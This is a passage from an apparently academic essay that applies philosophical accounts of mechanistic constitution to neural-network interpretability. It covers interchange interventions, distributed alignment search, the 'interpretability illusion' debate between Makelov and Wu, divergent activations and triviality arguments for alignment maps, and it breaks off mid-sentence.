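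Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket isn't causally between pedalling and moving, because pedalling doesn't affect it. The bracket is a standing condition, like the oxygen in a forest fire, which a burning match needs but doesn't cause. If standing conditions count as components anyway, gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen are components for nearly every phenomenon on earth. The obvious way to keep the bracket and exclude gravity is to accept only standing conditions that are parts of the thing that acts, here the bicycle, but this brings back the parthood condition that the new account was meant to do without.

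Applied to the network, the account would count the chip's power supply and the room's temperature as components. The parthood condition excludes both and keeps *y*₂, and it can do so without requiring any neurons to belong only to *y*₂.

Baumgartner and Casini also ask what "between" means. If it only means lying on a causal path, the activation experiment together with either of the other two would establish it, and matching would have no purpose. If it means that influence passes from the input through the component to the output, the experiments can give the wrong result when background conditions vary. For example, a switch might be able to start a pump only at night, while the pump feeds a fountain only by day. Experiments at different hours could show that the switch starts the pump and that the pump feeds the fountain, although the switch never works the fountain through the pump.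 Keeping the background constant prevents this error, and the test of the "and" network does so by leaving the second input on. In that network, *y*₁ counts as between the input and the output on either reading.

They also complain that the account can't be used to show that something isn't a component, because its conditions are only sufficient. Their last complaint is that it makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, whereas Craver originally aimed to distinguish the two. A researcher who only wants to know whether a subspace carries a variable from input to output could easily accept the second consequence. The first is a bigger problem, since it leaves no way to reject a bad candidate.

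### Coupling, regularities and the broadest definition

In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini proposed the No De-Coupling account, which develops the idea behind the fat-handedness criterion. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, summarize it as the view that constitution is a dependence we postulate because it best explains why nobody can break the coupling between a mechanism and its components. The account is "abductive", meaning it rests on an inference to the best explanation.

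If the whole is the "and" network's passage from inputs to answer, no experimenter can change it without changing something in the hidden layer or the output neuron. This coupling is equally tight whether we describe the hidden layer by its neurons or by its rotated coordinates, since each pair determines the other. So if the complete set of neurons qualifies, a complete set of subspaces does too, and the coupling gives no reason to choose between them.

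Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke base constitution on regularities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they follow John Mackie's analysis of causes. For example, a short circuit starts a house fire only together with other conditions, such as flammable material nearby, and those conditions would not have been enough without it. Other sets of conditions could also have started a fire. The short circuit is thus an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for the fire. On the regularity view, a component stands in this same relation to the phenomenon it helps make up.

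Both rotated coordinates fit the formula. When *y*₁ and *y*₂ are both 1, the answer is "true", and neither value guarantees this without the other. The neurons fit it less well. Across the network's four input combinations, *h*₁ is 0.60 only when both inputs are on, so this value always accompanies the answer "true" and *h*₂ seems redundant. However, intervening to set *h*₁ to 0.60 while *h*₂ is 0.94 gives "false", so *h*₂ does matter. A defender of the regularity view would have to include such cases among the regularities. Mackie's formula has no condition on location, and if a regularity theorist adds that components must lie within the mechanism, subspaces also meet that requirement.

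The least demanding proposal is Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson's 2012 definition, which is meant to cover mechanisms across the sciences. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a nearly identical "minimal mechanism" is widely accepted. This minimal version omits regularity, function and Woodward's requirement of separate changeability, and the encyclopedia notes that its terms can be made precise in "lax or demanding ways".

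A subspace qualifies under this definition most easily as an activity. The layer is the entity, and moving along a certain direction is one of its activities. The subspace counts as an entity only on a looser reading of that word. Either way, the requirement of organization still has some content. Hochstein contrasts a fluid, whose molecules can change places without altering its flow, with a synapse, which stops working if ion channels and neurotransmitters change places. The counts in the ticket network are more like the parts of the synapse. With a party of two adults and one child, an experimenter who swaps the values of the two counts lowers the price from 25 to 20. The swap matters because different weights apply to each count, not because of how the counts are arranged in space.

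## Subspaces that pass the test but do no work in normal operation

A successful interchange intervention shows that changing the activity in a subspace can change a network's answer. It doesn't show that the subspace is part of the mechanism that produces the answer in ordinary runs, because an intervention can put the network into a state that no input would cause. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes directions that the network seems not to use in ordinary runs, even though changing the activity along them changes the answer exactly as it would if the network followed a given algorithm.

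### A route that opens only during the intervention

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden neurons and no nonlinearity:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

Neuron 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. Neuron 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant. The input appears to affect the output only through neuron 3.

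Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Exchanging whatever carries *x* should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the experimenter exchanges | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| activity along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last exchange succeeds without changing neuron 3. The experimenter first measures the activity along the unit vector *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source. These values differ only because neuron 1 varies with the input. The experimenter then adds 2.83*v*, or (2, 2, 0), to the base, which raises both neurons by 2. The output doesn't depend on neuron 1, but it changes by twice as much as neuron 2, so it rises by 4.

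The general version has a perpendicular pair of unit vectors, a disconnected one *d* and a dormant one *m*. Let *a* and *b* be the layer's activations on the source and the base, and let *W* be the weights of the next stage. Patching along (*d* + *m*)/√2, which means performing an interchange intervention on that direction, changes the next stage's output by

½ (*d* · (*a* − *b*)) *Wm*.

In the example, this is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. Patching along *d* alone has no effect because *Wd* is zero, and patching along *m* alone has no effect because the base and the source have the same activity along *m*. For an unequal mixture, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α, where α is the angle between the mixture and *d*. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will favour equal mixtures.

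The combined direction has an IIA of 1 on every pair of inputs. It also meets the four conditions that Craver, Glennan and Povich consider sufficient for a component. Its activity rises when the input does, and setting it to the new value produces the new output. If the experimenter supplies the input 5 but holds the direction at its old value, the activations are (3, −2, 5) and the output stays at 1. The values also match across the experiments, since activity along the direction is always 0.71 or 3.54. The direction meets the conditions despite the problem because they concern only the candidate's own value and not the state of the rest of the layer.

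### The direction in GPT-2's eighth layer

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with whichever of two names appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the repeated name's position to the residual stream. Heads in later layers read this position and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

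Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the position of the name, one in that MLP's activations and one in the residual stream just after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output weights map them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation space, three quarters of it, therefore have no effect on the rest of the model and can contain disconnected directions.

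For each direction, the experimenters also patched the part that later stages read and the part that later stages ignore. No direction in the residual stream is completely ignored, so there they counted as "read" whatever three of the name-copying heads can respond to. Normally, the model favours the right name over the wrong one by odds of about 33 to 1. The first column of results gives the average share of this lead, in log-odds, that an exchange removes; at 100 percent, the two names are equally likely. The second column gives the share of exchanges after which the model outputs the wrong name, as the algorithm predicts.

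| What the experimenters exchange | Share of the lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| the MLP's whole activation vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| the DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the part of it that later stages read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the part they ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the part of it that the heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
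| the part they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't affect anything downstream is removed. Replacing the MLP's entire activity has almost no effect beyond slightly strengthening the right answer. The direction in the residual stream hardly depends on the part that can't affect anything downstream. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78, far above chance, with a direction that Makelov and colleagues derived without DAS, by calculating which change would most shift the later heads' attention between the two names.

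The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The choice of a single dimension doesn't explain it either, because Makelov and colleagues found signs of the same problem with a 100-dimensional MLP subspace, which removed 62 percent of the lead and changed 13 percent of answers.

In another control, Makelov and colleagues ran an MLP with random weights alongside the real one, scaled so that its output was about as large, and used DAS to find a direction in it. Adding the effect of patching this direction to the real MLP's output reduced the lead even more than patching the original direction had. A random MLP can't have learned to represent the position of a name, but it receives the residual stream, which contains that information, so some of its activity will vary with the name's position. Its output weights can also move the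 residual stream in almost any direction. They therefore expect to find such a direction in nearly any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated these edits by intervening on one direction. Without the ignored part, the imitation scored below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer. An edit can succeed by opening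 a dormant route, so its success isn't good evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues accept much of this but reject the word "illusion". They think the results are discoveries about distributed representations.

They first apply the test to neuron 3 of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real carrier of *x*. The output depends only on activity along (0, 2, 1), so neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With an input of 1 and a source of 5, patching with the first part raises the output to only 1.8, so neuron 3 also counts as an illusion under this test.

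This calculation leaves the first part at its reduced length. An exchange fully replaces the activity along a direction only if the vector has length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make neuron 3 do even worse on the test, but by this arithmetic it does better. The test still can't distinguish the two candidates in this network, because the combined direction of neurons 1 and 2 also gives 5 when rescaled in the same way. The output depends on only one direction, so patching that direction always transfers the whole answer.

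Their broader point doesn't depend on that calculation. Across all inputs, the network's activations form the line (*x*, 0, *x*), which need not be perpendicular to the directions the output ignores. In trained networks, too, natural variation will usually extend into ignored directions, so a good subspace may contain some of them.

They also describe the copying network in different coordinates. Let *u* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and *w* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2. The output is then √2*u* + √2*w* + *h*₃, whose terms are *x*, −*x* and *x*, so in this description the network copies its input twice and subtracts it once. The suspicious direction, *u*, carries one of the copies, and exchanging it without *w* disrupts the normal cancellation between them. Makelov and colleagues make a similar concession in an appendix. They choose coordinates in which the suspicious direction carries *x* alone and the other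 two are disconnected and dormant. In those coordinates, neuron 3 is the one that combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

Wu and colleagues are also unconvinced by the evidence from GPT-2. Their replication gave an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, close to the original figures. They regard 4 percent as a failure to find anything, since their work on Alpaca gave values around 85 percent. They also object that an exchange can remove a large share of the lead without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if an exchange lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it halves the lead but the answer stays the same.

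But that example starts from a near tie, while GPT-2 starts from odds of 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes almost half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' replication supports this assumption. No single head in layer 8 gave an IIA above zero for the name's position, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20 percent. So the variable is spread over many heads as well as over the neurons within them.

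The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to match an algorithm that always returns the source's answer, so its success tells us little about how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues suspect that these directions wouldn't work on other facts.

### Which disagreements are about facts

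Anyone can read all the copying network's weights, so nobody disputes how it works, only whether to call *u* part of its mechanism. If a mechanism includes every structure that would respond to an intervention, *u* belongs to it, and so do dormant routes generally. Wu and colleagues lean towards this view when they say that confirmed cases would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". A narrower definition, which includes only what produces the phenomenon in ordinary runs, excludes dormant routes, just as an explanation of why a hospital's lights are on would leave out a backup generator that isn't running.

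Most mechanists use the word in the narrower sense. Craver, for example, requires a component to be present in normal conditions. But even this sense doesn't settle the case of the copying network, because *x* and *x* − *x* + *x* describe its ordinary runs equally well.

Researchers could find out whether the directions for facts work on other facts by testing them on facts they didn't use in training. Experiments could also partly settle whether GPT-2's layer 8 MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name's position but cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues admit that their results don't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because even a random MLP has a direction that works, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and because it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task. Other researchers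 have found whole attention heads that work against each other, and they can measure each head's contribution separately. Two cancelling directions inside one MLP are harder to establish, since anyone can construct such a pair by taking the sum and difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues also assume that heads and MLPs are sensible units. A change of coordinates that made the suspicious MLP direction look normal would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They object to this because heads and MLPs seem to have different functions, such as manipulating text and recalling facts. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on previous findings about components rather than on the intervention itself.

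### Searching a network that has learned nothing

A random MLP inside a trained model still receives useful information. A stricter control is to apply DAS to a network that can't do the task at all. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues did this with the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. They left a network's weights at their random starting values, so its answers were right only half the time, and let DAS learn a rotation. The input had 16 dimensions, four for each of the four objects.

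DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Geiger and colleagues had predicted this increase because a larger layer contains more random structure for DAS to search. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure.

The result is reassuring about their trained networks, whose layers had only 16 or 32 neurons, but less so about very wide layers. A network that answers at chance has no mechanism for the task, so any gain in such a network shows only what an experimenter can make it do. Wu and colleagues compared a learned rotation with a random one for Alpaca, but that comparison doesn't measure this effect, because a random rotation involves no search. The better comparison is with a rotation learned on an untrained network of the same size.

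### Activations that no input produces

In both the copying network and the GPT-2 MLP, the interventions push activity outside its normal range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often this happens and when it matters.

Simple geometry shows why interventions should often produce activations that diverge from the model's normal ones. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce a point outside nearly any region, except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also found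 divergence in practice with three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and Boundless DAS.

They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a claim is about. The simplest case is a change along directions that the next stage ignores. In another case, later layers respond only to whether a coordinate *q* is positive. Suppose *q* is normally about 1 when another variable is low and about 3 when that variable is high. Patching *q* alone can set it to 1 while the other variable is high. This combination never occurs naturally, but later layers respond as before because *q* is still positive.

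A pernicious divergence activates a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden neurons, whose activations are

*r*₁ = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5), *r*₂ = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5) and *r*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network answers "A" if the sum of the three is positive and "B" otherwise. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates neuron 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates neuron 2. Those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

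Adding this difference to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the network's output to "A". This output comes entirely from neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the change only appears to confirm that the difference represents the class. If the experimenter moves the activations to the nearest average of natural A cases, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three neurons are inactive and the output is "B" again.

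Such an intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and an extra number that represents the context. After the intervention, the network answers "A" when this number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher. Without the intervention, the network never answers "C" when the number is below 1. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss this effect, and testing every possible context isn't feasible.

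Their remedy is to train the alignment to keep patched activations close to natural ones. For each exchange, the algorithm specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. The experimenter collects natural activations with those values and averages them to get a target *t*. If *p* is the patched activation vector, the extra penalty is

½‖*p* − *t*‖² − ½ cos(*p*, *t*),

which is smallest when the two vectors coincide. A multiplier sets how much the penalty counts relative to the usual DAS objective.

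Grant and colleagues first tried this with Boundless DAS on the price task that Wu and colleagues had used for Alpaca. With a small multiplier, divergence fell and IIA stayed the same or perhaps improved slightly. They then trained a small classifier on artificial data with ten classes, and used a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces matched to variables. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. The usual objective gave a distance of 0.032 and an IIA of 0.997, while the penalty alone gave 0.007 and 0.999. Alignments learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training, and runs with greater divergence tended to have lower accuracy on those classes (*R*² = 0.73).

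These results are promising, but the tests on new classes used only artificial data. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. They don't have a general way to tell which divergences are harmful, partly because this depends on the claim being made.

In the copying network, whether an unnatural patched state matters depends on the claim being tested. Exchanging neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, so even the neuron that supposedly carries *x* fails a strict requirement that patched states be natural. The only one-dimensional exchange that changes the activations and always gives a natural state is along (1, 0, 1), the line on which they already lie. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5). The patched states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) differ from (5, 0, 5) only in ways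 that don't affect the output, which is harmless to the claim that the layer transmits *x* but not to a claim about which neurons transmit it. The GPT-2 case is more serious because the patched MLP sends something unusual to the rest of the model. Its output normally barely distinguishes the two name orders, but after patching it distinguishes them strongly and in the opposite direction.

### Conditions for working in normal operation

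A subspace that carries a variable in ordinary runs should meet three conditions:

1. Activity in the subspace varies with the variable on natural inputs.
2. Later layers read that same variation.
3. After an exchange, everything that later layers respond to stays within the range, and the combinations of values, that natural inputs produce.

The direction in GPT-2's MLP fails the second condition because of the word "same": activity along it varies mostly in the part that later layers ignore and has its effect through the other part. Makelov and colleagues have evidence that the residual-stream direction meets the first two conditions, since activity along it clearly separates the two name orders and the later heads can read most of it. The adults' diagonal in the ticket network meets all three, because activity along it rises with each adult, the output neuron reads that activity, and exchanging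 it produces the activations of a real party, (5, 7).

The third condition can be too strict if two variables always occur together. Suppose every party in the training data had one child per adult. Exchanging only the adult count would then always produce an unfamiliar combination, but without such an exchange nobody could tell which count affects the price. Researchers therefore need natural inputs in which one variable changes without the other, or a separate reason to think the unfamiliar combination is harmless.

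None of the conditions is about location. A subspace can meet them while sharing every neuron with other subspaces, and a single neuron can fail them, as neurons 1 and 2 of the copying network do. The second condition depends on the order of computation, and Makelov and colleagues' argument against the MLP direction also relies on the boundary between the MLP and the residual stream. But as with Craver's conditions, the subspace only has to lie within a known component.

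## What limits the choice of parts once location does not

If parts don't need their own locations, some other constraint has to stop researchers from counting anything they like as a part. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons raise this problem for cells. The problem is sharper in neural networks, because one can prove how much an unrestricted choice of parts would allow.

### Triviality arguments

Philosophers of computation faced a similar problem earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if a system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped onto the program's states, then almost everything runs almost every program. Suppose a traffic light's program goes from red to green to amber. A rock in the sun is a different temperature at noon, one o'clock and two o'clock. If we label these temperatures "red", "green" and "amber", the rock has run the program by this definition.

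This works only because the labels don't have to fit anything beyond what actually happened. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must also preserve causal relations. Each component of a program's state needs a counterpart in the system, and the counterparts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test, since warming it to its "green" temperature at midnight doesn't bring about its "amber" temperature. Causal abstraction has the same kind of requirement, so one might expect it to be safe from triviality arguments.

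### Any algorithm in almost any network

It isn't safe if the alignment map can be anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider maps that recode a layer's activations in any one-to-one way, of which rotations are a very small subset. They prove that some such map makes any algorithm for a task match any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, even if the list is endless.
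2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer on every input.

The fifth assumption limits the theorem to networks and algorithms that solve the task, so it is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that "any neural network" can be mapped to "any algorithm". The result is still very strong, because a task usually has endless correct algorithms, most of them absurd.

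The ticket network shows how the proof works. Suppose someone claims that the network has a variable for whether the number of adults is odd. The claimed algorithm rounds the number of adults down to an even number, adds one if the number was odd, and then computes the price, which is always right. Let the base be a party of two adults and one child, and the source a party of three adults and two children. Replacing the base's odd-or-even value with the source's should give three adults and one child, at a price of 35.

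The builder of the map numbers all the possible parties, with 1 for the base and 2 for the source, and gives the layer two new coordinates, both equal to the party's number. The base becomes (1, 1) and the source becomes (2, 2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 1), a code that no party has, so the map can send it to any activations that aren't already taken. The builder can tell from the code which two parties the experimenter combined, and can look up the price that the algorithm predicts for them. The builder can then choose activations that produce this price, such as (5, 3), which correspond to a party of four adults and minus one child and give 2.5 × 5 + 7.5 × 3 = 35.

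Doing this for every pair of parities makes the odd-or-even variable pass every interchange intervention, although nothing in the network distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. The map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting.

Geiger and colleagues regard this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because the interventions actually have the predicted effects. They also suggest reading the theorem more positively, as a recipe for controlling a network in the algorithm's terms, one variable at a time. But this kind of control is poor evidence about parts, because the experimenter supplies the table and the network only has to be able to produce each answer from some set of activations.

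### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that they can be learned from a limited number of examples. To test whether they can, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: one that selects groups of neurons without recoding them, a learned rotation like the one in DAS, and a reversible neural network, which can learn a complicated one-to-one recoding. They scored all three on examples they had not used for learning.

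The first experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. Rotations matched the two relations well in the early layers and much less well in the third, as in the original DAS experiments. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the more powerful map removes even the rough location that DAS had provided. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA above 80 percent.

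The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. As in the GPT-2 experiments, the models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the variable was the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, yet the reversible network gave perfect IIA for untrained models of all four sizes. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. A likely explanation is that IIA scores only runs in which activations are exchanged, and the map can determine where the exchanged activations end up, regardless of what the model would do without the exchange.

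Learning such maps isn't always possible. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50 percent even with the reversible network. When the researchers reduced the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted more than 99 percent of them, which suggests that it had too little capacity for the full set. This case supports Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on how hard the maps were to find, but the results for untrained language models do not.

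### A circuit that never stores one of its variables

An alignment map doesn't have to be complicated to find a variable that seems not to be there. An example is the circuit from Geiger and colleagues that judges two pairs without recording whether the second pair matches. The four objects *A*₁ to *A*₄ are each 0 or 1. The circuit stores two values:

- *D*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, and 0 otherwise.
- *D*₂ is 1 if the two pairs are alike, and 0 otherwise. The circuit computes it directly from all four objects.

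The output copies *D*₂, which records whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. Since *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, one can still work out whether *A*₃ = *A*₄: the second pair matches exactly when *D*₁ = *D*₂. One can therefore describe the circuit in new variables, with *B*₁ = *D*₁ for the first pair and *B*₂ = 1 when *D*₁ = *D*₂ for the second. In these variables, the circuit appears to check each pair and then compare the results.

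Take the objects 1, 1, 0, 1, so that the first pair matches and the second doesn't:

| What the experimenter does | *D*₁ | *D*₂ | *B*₂ (second pair matches) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | not alike |
| sets *D*₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not alike |
| sets *B*₁ to 0 and keeps *B*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | alike |
| sets *B*₂ to 1 and keeps *B*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | alike |

The interventions on *B*₁ and *B*₂ have exactly the effects that the usual algorithm predicts. But setting *D*₁ alone changes the reading for the second pair, although neither object in that pair has changed. *D*₁ never affects the answer, because the output depends only on *D*₂. Without *D*₁, the circuit would still answer every question correctly, but nobody could tell from *D*₂ alone whether the second pair matches.

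An observer can recover whether *A*₃ = *A*₄ from the circuit's state, but no step in the circuit computes this separately or uses it, so it isn't a part of the circuit. The interventions on the new variables can't establish this without the wiring, which shows what each stored value depends on and what reads it. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that the circuit doesn't really implement the algorithm, but they are inclined to treat a translation of this kind as enough for implementation. They argue that if we only want to explain one fixed relation between inputs and outputs, it is hard to see what more we could demand than the interventions provide.

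### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to restrict alignment maps is to allow only linear ones, such as rotations. This excludes the odd-or-even variable in the ticket network, because activity along a direction can rise or fall steadily with the number of adults but can't alternate between odd and even numbers.

Some experimental evidence also supports the restriction. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, performance on the names task began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's IIA improved on a similar schedule, whereas the most complex map's was almost perfect from the beginning. A method for finding the parts of an ability should presumably find less when the ability is absent. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't formalize it. They also note that the linear map's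 IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn some of the task.

But linear maps don't always give a single answer. The ticket network's layer can also be described by the coordinates

*p* = 2.5*h*₁ + 7.5*h*₂ and *q* = 3*h*₁ − *h*₂.

*p* and *q* lie along perpendicular directions, so apart from scaling they are another rotation of the layer. *p* is the price, which the output copies while ignoring *q*. For six adults and one child, the layer is at (5, 7), *p* is 65 and *q* is 8. The number of adults is (4*p* + 5*q*)/50, or 6. We can describe the layer as holding two counts that the output neuron combines, or as already holding the price along with a quantity that the output doesn't use, as in the circuit with *D*₁ and *D*₂. Every step in the network is linear, so its responses to interventions fit both descriptions. If the network had a second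 output that used only the number of adults, *q* would no longer be unused, and the description in terms of counts would be simpler.

A more serious objection is that some networks seem to use codes that no linear map can separate. For example, small recurrent networks that repeat sequences use what Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) call an onion representation, in which the direction of the activity gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the position.

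For a simplified version, let *u* be the direction for A and *w* the direction for B, and let the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then

1*u* + 0.1*w* + 0.01*u* = 1.01*u* + 0.1*w*.

Changing the last symbol to B should give 1*u* + 0.11*w*. No subspace contains the last symbol without the others, because the first and third symbols lie along the same line. But the code is orderly, like a number whose last digit one can change without changing the rest. Such changes obey the two laws that make digits behave like separate variables. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss this structure.

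Other examples are less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that they represent numbers on a helix. Although a circle is curved, it lies in a plane, which is a subspace, so DAS could exchange one day for another by exchanging the whole plane. The circle does conflict with the idea that each feature is a single direction, because moving from one day to the next rotates the activity by about 51 degrees, a seventh of a circle, instead of adding the same vector each time. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn accordingly describe linearity in terms of how features add and scale, which allows a feature to have several dimensions.

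A code that is nonlinear for one variable is sometimes linear for another. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the board game Othello and found a nonlinear representation of which squares held black or white pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation of whether a square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. For these reasons, the linear restriction is a useful default, but its failures don't show that a network has no parts.

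### Prediction on new inputs

One could instead accept any map, provided it still works on new inputs. The table for the ticket network fails this test because it has no entries for parties its builder left out.

The results with Pythia depended heavily on whether the maps were tested on new names. At first, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for learning and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When they used separate sets of names, even the complex maps stopped working on the untrained model. On the trained model, the reversible network still gave perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the apparent variable in the untrained model was an artefact of the search. These results don't favour linear maps over nonlinear ones, since both worked on the trained model.

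Geiger and colleagues defend a related standard, that a variable in a network should help us predict what the network does in unfamiliar cases. Similarly, if a child judges whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows pointing up or down. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find variables in language models, then used those variables to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. For example, one task is to check whether a price falls between two limits, and a variant gives the prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

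Prediction is a better standard than IIA on familiar inputs, but a prediction can fail either because the researcher has found the wrong parts or because the network's real parts work only on familiar inputs. A network that has memorized its answers still has a mechanism, though the mechanism's parts may be useless on new inputs. Identifying those parts correctly should let a researcher predict where the network fails, even if they don't help it succeed.

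### Simplicity

The table's complexity also counts against it. With 100 parties, the odd-or-even map needs an entry for each of 10,000 pairs, whereas the map for the two counts needs one number, an angle of 45 degrees. We can reasonably suspect that a very long map is performing the computation attributed to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues add that learning seems to favour compact solutions, so a simple algorithm may be more likely to resemble what a network has learned.

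There is no agreed way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy, for example to decide whether a gain of five points in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) justifies twice as many parameters. Researchers had the same dispute over probes, the classifiers that predict a variable from a layer's activity, because a sufficiently complex probe can compute the variable itself. Some proposed testing whether a probe could memorize random labels, and others proposed measuring its description length. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate was never settled and now extends to causal abstraction.

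### What later layers can read

A more principled restriction is that a variable counts as a part of the mechanism only if the rest of the network can use it.

The network that compares pairs of objects provides a clear case. As Sutter and colleagues define it, only a weighted sum separates the third layer from the answer. Suppose that two subspaces of that layer carry the two relations. Let the first subspace add *s*₁ to the sum if the first pair matches and *s*₀ if it doesn't, and let the second add *t*₁ or *t*₀ in the same way. Hold the rest of the layer constant and include its contribution in *s*₁ and *s*₀. If a positive sum means "alike", the network needs

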